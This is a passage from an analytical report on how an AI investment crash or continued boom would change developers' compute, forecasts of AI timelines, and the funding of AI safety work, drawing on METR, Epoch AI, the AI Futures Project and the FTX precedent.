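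A bankruptcy would then change who does the research more than how much computing power exists. Anthropic's main suppliers also compete with it, and Forlini reports that the company has warned that these suppliers may put their own needs first. They could keep returned chips for their own models during a shortage, but would have little reason in a glut to refuse any customer who could pay.

### Which developers could keep building

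| Developer | Computing used, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Main source of money | Main weakness in a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | Investors and customers | Needs new investment |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | Alphabet's other businesses | Competes with cloud customers for chips |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | Customers and money from investors | Fixed payments if revenue falls |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | Meta's advertising | Shareholders may lose patience |
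| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | SpaceX, including rent from other developers | Tenants may leave |

Epoch AI's ranges are wide, especially for Google DeepMind, which could have had anywhere from 1.0 million to 2.5 million.

Google DeepMind is in the strongest position of the five. Alphabet owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly three times what DeepMind used. If cloud customers left, Alphabet could give DeepMind the chips they had been using without buying or borrowing anything. It could also decide to prioritize search and advertising for funding, since free cash flow was already negative before any slump.

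OpenAI could not protect its research in the same way. It plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. If half of that still goes to research, cancelling all research computing would save about $6 billion a quarter, well short of the $10.9 billion adjusted loss in the third quarter. Without new investment, OpenAI would also have to use its reserves, raise prices or cut other costs.

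Anthropic falls between the two. It was close to covering its costs in the third quarter, and it can drop its expensive short-term computing first. After that, its contracts would keep its computing power high even if revenue fell, until its cash ran low.

A developer can also keep increasing its computing power by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing stock, even if that stock grows slowly. The five developers together probably used less than half of the stock at the end of 2025. If a developer with 5% of the stock in 2026 doubled its share by 2028 in the correction scenario, its computing power would rise more than fourfold, from about 2.9 million to 13 million H100-equivalents, while total spending halved. Only a few developers could do this at once, and each would need enough money to outbid other buyers.

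## Converting computing power into AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing a month of an engineer's work without help. A crash in AI investment could push that forecast back for two reasons. Developers would have less computing power and fewer staff, which would slow research. The crash might also be evidence that AI had been progressing more slowly than people believed, which would be a reason to expect later dates even if no data centre closed.

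### What a crash causes and what it reveals

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be on a fast path, which reaches a milestone in 2030, or a slow path, which reaches it in 2036. The average date is 2033. Suppose also that a crash is twice as likely on the slow path, because disappointing products earn less. If a crash happens, the probability of the slow path rises from one half to two thirds, and the average date moves to 2034.

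If the crash also removes computing power, which would by itself cause a delay of a year and a half, adding that delay to the first shift moves the average date to the middle of 2035. But the forecaster's date for the slow path probably assumed weak investment already, since investors would not keep funding a disappointing technology. In that case the lost computing power delays only the fast path, from 2030 to mid-2031, and the average date is the middle of 2034, a year earlier, because adding both effects in full counts a year of delay twice.

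Forecasters can also count the same news twice. If a forecaster has already pushed back their predicted date because test results stalled, and those same results then lead investors to start a crash, the crash adds no further evidence about AI. The only new reason to change the date is the loss of computing power.

The strength of a crash as evidence about AI also depends on its cause. AI suppliers' shares fell steeply in November 2026 after an election. That fall is evidence about politics but provides almost none about AI models. A crash that began because customers stopped paying for AI would be much stronger evidence that the technology had disappointed.

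### A model in which progress follows research compute

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two equations:

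Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon and C is the computing power used for training. A measures how good the training algorithms are, so if A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful training. E is the computing power researchers use for experiments, λ is how strongly experiments speed up the search for better algorithms, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find.

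Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate is steady only when A^β and E^λ grow equally fast, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If algorithms improve faster than that for a while, new ideas become scarce and the improvement slows.

The time horizon's growth is then γ × (growth of C + growth of A), where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective training compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, this becomes:

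growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, so the horizon grows about nine tenths as fast as research compute. The proportionality matters more than the exact figure, because it means that halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the rate of progress.

For example, the newsletter Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete tasks of around three hours. Four doublings at seven months each would raise that to 48 hours in 28 months. If research compute grows half as fast, each doubling takes 14 months and all four take 56 months.

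### The test on Llama and Qwen models

The proportionality requires γ to stay constant as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so differences in their time horizons should come from compute alone. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a constant γ would give both families straight lines with the same slope.

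A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained all three Llama models on the same text, which was too little for the biggest one. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

This small test provides decent support. It used only two families, and many of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. Some flattening also remained after the correction. If that flattening is real, each increase in compute yields a smaller gain than the one before, and delays are longer than the main forecast implies. AI would then reach one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

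### The forecast and what has happened since

The forecast uses OpenAI's computing plans up to 2030, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. AI would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2029 on the old trend, but in 2033 with the slowdown. At 80% reliability, the delay for the same tasks is seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth in computing power they require falls in the slow period. If growth stays normal for two years and then halves, a milestone that was three years away arrives one year late, while one that was six years away arrives four years late.

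Progress has since been much faster than the seven-month trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 update, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. If the recent pace continued from GPT-5's release in August 2025, AI would be able to complete one-month tasks around mid-2027, before either date in the forecast. Halving this growth rate would only return progress to its speed from 2019 to 2025.

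The acceleration also appears outside METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. It links the change to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, because developers could no longer expand it so quickly. That fits the compute model, since the spurt would have come from rapid growth in a kind of training compute that started small.

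Time horizons are also becoming a worse measure of AI progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. A crash in 2027 might therefore slow progress without clearly affecting measured time horizons.

### What a tenfold cut would do

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI, estimated in 2026 that cutting a developer's research compute tenfold would slow the developer's progress about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The estimate is for an equal cut to experiments, automated research and training.

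The estimate compares two developers at the same level of ability. One keeps its computing power constant from then on, while the other loses nine tenths of its computing power and never regains it. The loss would be more than sixfold for a developer whose computing power would otherwise have kept growing. The estimate also has little direct bearing on an investment slump in which the stock of chips still grows.

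It treats training as a flow, an amount added each year. Suppose a developer has put 100 units of training into its best model and would add another 100 next year, using algorithms ten times as good. If it adds all 100, they are worth 1,000 old units and the total reaches 1,100. If a tenfold cut means it adds only 10, they are worth 100 old units and the total reaches 200.

Cutting the accumulated 100 units to 10 would be wrong, because the developer still has its model. It would be equally wrong to multiply all 110 units by the better algorithms, which would give 1,100 and make the cut look harmless. A new algorithm improves only the training that a developer does with it. (In reality the cut would also slow the search for better algorithms, so even 200 is too high.)

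In symbols, dX/dt = T × S, where X is accumulated effective training, T is the yearly amount of raw training and S is the quality of the software. Software improves at a rate equal to research effort divided by S^d, where d measures how quickly further gains get harder. Let m be the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and N the overall slowdown. The developer with a tenth of the training needs software 10/N times as good as its rival's at the same level of ability, and finding better software is harder. The slowdown therefore satisfies N = m × (10/N)^d, which gives:

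N = (m × 10^d)^(1/(1+d))

With illustrative values of 3.6 for m and 1 for d, the slowdown N is the square root of 36, or 6. If software gains never got harder to achieve, N would be 3.6, and if they got harder extremely fast, it would approach 10.

For smaller cuts, the same relationship implies that the speed of progress is proportional to research compute raised to the power 0.78. Halving research compute would make progress about 1.7 times slower, with a range of 1.5 to 1.9. In the earlier example of OpenAI losing its investors and cutting research compute by 40%, a year's progress would take about 18 months.

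These numbers depend on uncertain inputs, above all the current speed of software progress. The estimate of how much experiments matter comes partly from a poll of AI researchers. The model also assumes that developers can keep improving one AI model indefinitely. If some advances require training a new AI model from scratch, a developer with a tenth of the computing power would fall further behind.

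### How much progress comes from software

Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that better algorithms now matter more than larger training runs. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) adds that some took far fewer, and that some models below that threshold advanced the frontier.

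An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers get perhaps 40% of that during training. The 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic used at the end of 2025 could therefore perform 10^26 operations in about two and a half days. Even after a severe funding cut, Anthropic could still train a model using that many operations. It would mainly lose experiments, including those it uses to learn how to train models with so little computing power.

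In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms improve because researchers have computing power for experiments, so software can account for most of the progress and still depend on chips. The disclosure therefore does not refute their model. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Whitfill and colleagues infer that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 37. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* found that developers need around six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an annual figure of 16 to 60 times.

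The highest figures measure how cheaply a later model can match an earlier one. Matching is easier than being first, because a follower knows what is possible and can learn from the leader's outputs. So in a slump, existing abilities would keep getting cheaper quickly, even if new ones took longer to appear.

Some algorithms also give large efficiency gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. Developers whose training runs stopped growing would miss these gains. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and scale changes little in that time.

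### AI researchers and scarce experiments

AI systems now do part of the research, which could soften the effect of a funding cut. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which staff spent eleven weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

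Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate of the speedup as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, so either Anthropic is unusual or its earlier scores were too low. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

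Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If that is right, progress is no longer proportional to computing power, and a developer that lost funding could make up part of the loss with AI labour.

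Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% share attributed to AI and puts it below half. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and the additional experiments then account for part of the acceleration.

The calculation uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With research compute fixed, doubling the speed of progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute fell by 40%, progress would slow by about a fifth, and the developer would need roughly 50% more labour to make up for it. AI could plausibly supply that extra 50%, but a 3.5-fold increase would be much harder to achieve.

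The formula allows labour to replace experiments without limit, which is generous because researchers cannot learn whether an idea works at large scale without testing it close to that scale. A discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, describes a similar limit within labour. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and AI can't help with that work, even instant coding can at most double their output.

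In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forecasting model behind the sixfold estimate, further improvements in automated coding likewise matter less and less as the supply of experiments runs short. Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments worth running, then helps most. A developer with few chips but excellent judgement could waste less of its computing power.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic's computing power was growing fast while METR was there. A bottleneck in experiments would be hardest to see in such a period and would appear first in a slump.

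AI assistance would therefore probably soften a modest cut but help much less with a deep one. It also runs on chips, so each automated researcher a developer adds leaves less computing power for experiments.

### Delays in the three scenarios

Both models can convert the three spending scenarios into delays relative to the boom. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, AI reaches a given ability when research compute reaches a given amount. The boom has 271 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, and the correction reaches the same amount around the end of 2030, a delay of about two years.

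The other method extends the AI Futures Project's estimate. It assumes that research speed at any given level of AI ability is proportional to research compute to the power 0.78, then calculates when total research in each scenario matches that in the boom. Both methods assume that research keeps a constant share of the world's computing stock. The delays in the table are rough, and those beyond 2030 assume that each scenario's spending trend continues.

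| Milestone that the boom reaches at the end of | Plateau, by amount of compute | Plateau, by total research | Correction, by amount of compute | Correction, by total research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5 months | 1 month | 13 months | 2 months |
| 2028 | 10 months | 3 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| 2029 | 16 months | 6 months | 31 months | 13 months |

A correction would therefore delay a 2028 milestone by six months to two years. The AI Futures Project's 80% interval gives a range of four to seven months for the lower end, so the choice of method affects the estimate much more than the uncertainty within it.

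The longer delays are probably too long for the first years, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress adjusts at once to the new growth rate of computing power. In practice, discoveries made before a crash would keep yielding improvements for a while. The shorter delays are probably too short, because progress in the AI Futures Project's model slows more sharply right after a cut than the model's long-run figure implies. For a milestone in 2028, a delay of about a year is a reasonable middle guess.

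None of these figures includes the evidential effect. They also describe the industry as a whole, and a single developer could fall much further behind if it lost most of its research compute while the world's stock kept growing.

Many effects would also arrive late. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, points out that past investment has already "baked in" much of the growth in computing power, so a cut in investment might have little effect for a couple of years. Todd adds that further advances could revive investment by then. The table reflects this lag, since a correction barely delays milestones due in 2027 if progress depends on total research.

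### Why a continued boom gains less than it costs

The boom costs $920 billion (about 60%) more than the plateau in 2027 and 2028, and brings a milestone due at the end of 2028 forward by three to ten months. Chips improve every year in the plateau too, and both scenarios start with everything companies bought up to 2026.

The computing stock grew by 185% in 2026. Even in the boom, growth would slow to about 140% in 2027 and 80% in 2030. If progress follows the growth of computing power, a forecaster who extends the 2026 pace of progress to the end of the decade is therefore assuming that computing power will grow faster than it does in the boom.

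Much of the remaining gain disappears if Epoch AI is right about lead times, or if the revenue growth that sustains the boom comes from heavier use of AI models, because that use would leave fewer chips for research.

The boom could still shorten timelines considerably if its extra chips arrive just before AI can automate research. Developers would then have the computing power a few months earlier, at a time when each month of research produces the most progress.

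### A crash before or after AI automates research

Timing affects both how much progress slows and how many months of delay result. In the formula Tadepalli uses, halving research compute while people do most of the research slows software progress by 27%, because the staff remain in place. If AI did all the research and ran on the same chips, halving them would also halve the labour, and progress would slow by 50%.

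The AI Futures Project's simulations show a similar but smaller difference. A tenfold cut slows progress about sixfold in the median case, but only about fivefold if it happens two years before AI can take over all of a developer's coding.

The delay in calendar time is still longer when the crash comes early. Suppose a developer with frozen computing power is three years from a milestone. Halving its research compute slows progress by a factor of about 1.6, so the milestone arrives almost two years late. If automation has left the same milestone only four months away, a slowdown by a factor of 1.7 delays it by less than three months.

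The fastest forecasts leave little time for a crash to matter. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that if the acceleration that METR found were to compound, a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) within a year. On that path, a fall in investment in 2027 would affect the supply of chips only after superintelligence had arrived. Investors might also reverse the fall quickly once they saw what AI could do.

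*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, spring 2026) gives good reasons to doubt the extrapolation. Anthropic's recent jump may have other explanations, such as an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not repeat. If that contributed much, full automation is further away, and a crash in 2027 or 2028 would still come early enough to delay it by years. The length of the delay therefore depends as much on how close AI is to automating research as on how far spending falls.

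### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

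Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that this six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The postponement is short because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can use the six weeks to find better algorithms, which benefit the next model when its training begins.

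Restrictions on research itself have larger effects. Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that continuing this throughout the automation of research would delay full automation by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

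An industry-wide limit on computing power would have an even larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers move computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of developers' computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Their example developer uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research before the change, so the limit would cut that share by more than three quarters.

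A general shortage of capital is more like this cap than like Anthropic's delay, because it could reduce experiments as well as final training runs, would last for years, and would affect rivals too. But it would affect companies less evenly than a rule would. Google DeepMind could draw on Alphabet's chips while OpenAI looked for investors. If only OpenAI ran out of money, its rivals could hire its researchers and rent the chips it gave up, and the industry might lose very little time.

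## Estimating what a crash or a boom would do to safety spending

A crash would affect funders of AI safety work unequally, because some hold nearly all their wealth in AI shares and others hold very few. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder outside the AI developers. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

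### Who pays for safety work

Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient's 2025 safety grants, including policy, training and related work, at about $400 million. The bulletin's figures for all foundations and funds add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but many of them are guesses.

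The largest guess, that Coefficient will give $1 billion to safety in 2026, is probably too high. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion across all its causes in 2026. About half of that is for global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Giving $1 billion to safety would use up the other half, leaving nothing for animal welfare or housing. Coefficient also warned in March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. If it gives $600 million to safety instead, the total for all foundations is about $1.4 billion.

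The table values Anthropic's shares at $120, about their price on 4 December 2026.

| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations, safety grants in 2025 | $550m | Mostly awarded, partly estimated |
| Foundations, safety grants in 2026 | $1.4bn | Estimated |
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes, last eight months | $1bn | Committed, with several hundred million dollars paid |
| OpenAI Foundation, diseases and AI resilience | $25bn | Pledged |
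| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $102bn | Set aside in shares, with no timetable for grants |
| Anthropic staff pledges and the company's match | $96bn | Pledged, amount estimated |
| Anthropic founders | $162bn | Pledged, revocable |
| New philanthropic assets from AI | $370bn | Projected |
| Developers' own safety work | Unpublished | Unknown |

Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, made the $370 billion projection in May. It covers the OpenAI Foundation and the shares that Anthropic's founders and staff intend to give away, so this money is already counted in other rows. Those holdings are now worth about $425 billion, mainly because Anthropic's price has risen. Ransohoff assumed that donors would give away 10% of the total each year, or $37 billion, across all causes. If a tenth of that went to safety, it would more than triple what foundations now spend on it.

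The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, shows how far grants can lag behind wealth. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). That is less than 0.03% of its assets. OpenAI then said the Foundation would invest at least $1 billion over a year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced over $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 local nonprofits that will share $50 million. The bulletin's estimate for AI safety, including biosecurity and cybersecurity, is $250 million in 2026.

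Anthropic's giving is at an even earlier stage. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explains that the company has put 846.8 million shares into its wholly owned Public Benefit Fund. The company adds between one and three shares for each share that staff pledge. The seven founders have promised 80% of their holdings, but Anthropic told investors that the promises are not legally binding. None of these donors has said how much will go to safety.

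AI developers may well spend more on safety than all the foundations combined, though no large developer publishes a figure. If 5% of the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026 was for safety, it spent on safety computing at an annual rate of about $970 million.

Some developers also support outside work without paying cash. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in AI tools, training and technical help for cyberdefence (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). Thinking Machines offers researchers up to $50,000 each in computing credits (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Credits cost a developer very little when its chips are idle, so this kind of help might survive a slump better than cash grants.

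Governments spend less on safety. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute in 2023, and Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for 2024. The institutes' budgets depend on taxes and politics rather than share prices. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that such institutes have had trouble keeping staff. A crash that lowered pay at AI companies would make it easier for them to do so.

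### A stress test for grants

A 50% fall in AI shares would not be extreme. Nvidia lost more than half its value in 2018 and again in 2022. An 80% fall would roughly match the fall in American technology shares after March 2000.

If a donor holds a fraction *a* of their wealth in AI shares and those shares fall by a fraction *f*, the donor keeps 1 − *a* × *f* of their wealth, provided their other assets hold their value. If AI shares halve, a donor with 40% of their wealth in them keeps 80% of it, and a donor with everything in them keeps half.

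No foundation publishes its exposure in this form, so the percentages in the next table are assumptions. They are fairly high because some of the donors were early investors in AI. Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the charity now called Macroscopic bought shares in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. They or their foundations supply much of the money in the bulletin. Another assumption is that each funder keeps giving the same share of its wealth.

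| Source | Wealth in AI shares | Can it sell? | Safety grants in 2026 ($m) | After a 50% fall ($m) | After an 80% fall ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 40% | Mostly | 600 | 480 | 408 |
| Longview's donors | 60% | Varies | 350 | 245 | 182 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 100% | Only in private sales | 250 | 125 | 50 |
| Smaller foundations | 60% | Partly | 190 | 133 | 99 |
| Total | | | 1,390 | 983 | 739 |

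Total grants fall by 29% when AI shares halve and by 47% when they lose four fifths of their value. Even the lower total is above what foundations gave in 2025. But other investments would probably fall too. If they lost 20% in the milder crash and 30% in the deeper one, grants would drop to about $870 million and $570 million respectively.

The OpenAI Foundation's safety spending is the least predictable entry in the table. Its expected safety grants are only 0.15% of its assets, so it could afford them even if those assets lost 80% of their value. But it needs a buyer for some of its shares, and OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange. In a crash, the Foundation might keep its grants steady by selling a little stock privately, or it might find no buyers and stop making grants.

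Anthropic's donors aren't in the table because most of them cannot sell yet. Most shareholders face restrictions of up to 180 days after the November share sale, and the founders face up to a year. A crash during that time would reduce the value of their pledges before they could move any money into safer assets. The company's fund and the pledges would be worth $180 billion after a 50% fall and $72 billion after an 80% fall, which is still about 50 times what foundations will spend on safety this year. The share price therefore matters less than whether these donors follow through and whether they give to safety.

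A fall in prices also takes time to reduce grants. If a foundation bases its budget on its average wealth over three years, and its wealth halves and stays there, its grants will be 17% below their original level in the first year, 33% below in the second and 50% below in the third. This gives organisations time to find other donors.

When a foundation cuts its giving, funding for new applicants can fall by a much larger percentage than the total. Suppose a foundation gives $1 billion a year and has promised $600 million of that to existing grantees. If it cuts its total by 30%, to $700 million, and keeps those promises, new grants fall by 75%, from $400 million to $100 million.

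Money that a donor has already given away is protected from a crash only if the donated shares have been sold. Many technology workers use donor-advised funds, accounts for charitable money that the donor can direct but not take back. Suppose someone with $100 million in AI shares puts $20 million of them into such a fund, which sells them and buys government bonds. After an 80% crash in AI shares, the donor has $16 million left, but the fund still has $20 million for charity. If the fund had kept the shares, it would have $4 million.

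Moskovitz and Tuna took one of those steps in 2025, when they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The couple can no longer get that money back, but its value still depends on Anthropic's share price for as long as the nonprofit holds the stake.

### What happened after FTX collapsed

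Safety funding has already been through one crash. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 with plans to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. By September it had committed about $160 million to more than 110 nonprofits working on AI, pandemics and other long-term risks. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

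Some organisations lost money they had already received. Bankruptcy law lets administrators recover some payments that a company made before it collapsed. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed to repay about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, said it would return $1.25 million.

Organisations that had counted on two independent funders saw both become poorer in the same year. Meta's shares fell by 64% in 2022, which reduced Moskovitz's fortune, and Open Philanthropy, the other main funder, paused most new grants for long-term risks and then became more selective.

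It is hard to say exactly when funding recovered, because the Future Fund did not clearly separate its AI grants from the rest. Meta's shares were back at a record high by January 2024, but Coefficient's technical safety grants were only $46 million that year and did not pass $150 million until 2025. The donors' wealth therefore recovered in about a year, but this was not enough to restore large-scale grants, which took about three. Coefficient attributes the later growth to better AI models, which made safety experiments more practical, and to a simpler approval process.

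FTX missed out on large gains because it had to sell its stake in Anthropic at a bad time. It had paid $500 million for the stake, and its administrators sold it in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, a small fraction of what it would be worth now.

Unlike FTX's collapse, an AI crash would not put past donations at risk. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites Jeff Kaufman, a biosecurity researcher, who points out that nobody could demand the return of donations from legitimately earned shares just because their price had later fallen. Organisations would lose only future grants, so an ordinary crash should be less abrupt for them than FTX's fraud, even if it destroys far more wealth.

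### Safety teams inside AI companies

There are only a few known cases of companies cutting safety teams. In early 2023, Microsoft dismissed the last members of its ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020. At the time, Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs and investing billions in OpenAI. It kept a separate office that set its rules for responsible AI. Twitter dismissed most of its team for ethics in machine learning in November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company with borrowed money. Both teams mostly studied bias and harm to users rather than the dangers of highly capable AI, so these cases are an imperfect guide to what a developer would cut today.

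OpenAI's case is more relevant, and it happened during a boom. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling AI smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that, and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Its two leaders left that month, and OpenAI broke up the team. The team went short because chips were scarce and other projects took priority. A lack of money cannot explain the shortage, since investors were eager to fund OpenAI throughout.

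A company short of cash would save little by dismissing safety staff. Coefficient finds that safety researchers at big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year. A team of 100 people earning $2 million a year each would cost $50 million a quarter, less than 0.5% of OpenAI's adjusted loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Cutting the computing used for safety research would be more tempting, but capabilities experiments use the same expensive chips and bring in no immediate revenue either, so it isn't obvious that safety would lose a larger share of its computing than capabilities would.

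SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* argues that a listing forces a company to choose between its mission and its shareholders' interests, unless founders keep control through special shares. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust can appoint most of the board (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Outside shareholders therefore cannot easily force Anthropic to cut safety work. Its suppliers may have more influence in a slump, because it must keep paying for computing it has already ordered.

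There is also some evidence that a rich company can more easily make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. A company about to miss a payment to its suppliers would find such a delay much harder to accept. But this is one decision by one company, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 and 2024 suggests the opposite. On this evidence, safety work does not automatically grow as fast as capabilities in a boom, and nobody has yet seen what a leading developer cuts when it runs out of cash.

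### The politics of a crash

Benjamin Todd argued in 2024 that a crash would hurt AI safety. Donors' wealth might halve. People who had warned about AI would look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and politicians would lose their sense of urgency. Projects would close, morale would suffer, and the resulting arguments would attract hostile press. He expected the loss of funding to be milder than in 2023, and thought the risks would probably arrive more slowly, which would partly offset the harm.

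Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser, sees the same moment as an opportunity. AI companies would be short of money, their executives would be busy with survival, and the press would have turned against them. Environmentalists, artists, workers and safety advocates could then join forces to win limits on computing power, protection for workers and legal liability for harmful products. Ellen accepts that rules aimed specifically at human-level AI would be harder to win, because the public would have stopped believing in it.

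Earlier crashes led to tough laws. Congress broke up the electricity holding companies in 1935, a few years after Samuel Insull's empire failed, and tightened accounting rules in 2002, days after WorldCom went bankrupt. But those laws dealt with the financial abuses that had cost investors money, and did not restrict electricity or the internet. An AI crash might similarly lead to strict rules on circular deals and hidden debt, but few on testing dangerous models. A government worried about jobs and pensions might even try to rescue the industry.

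Ellen's plan also depends on the strongest companies losing influence. In the correction scenario, OpenAI and CoreWeave might fail, but Alphabet and Microsoft would remain among the richest companies in the world and could still afford to lobby.

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* makes a gloomier forecast of public opinion. It predicts that after a crash, journalists and funders would lose interest and talented young people would avoid the field. The benefit, it argues, would be more time to work on alignment, because a bubble would show that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were not leading to AI as capable as people. But a crash wouldn't show that, because a bubble can burst while the models keep improving.

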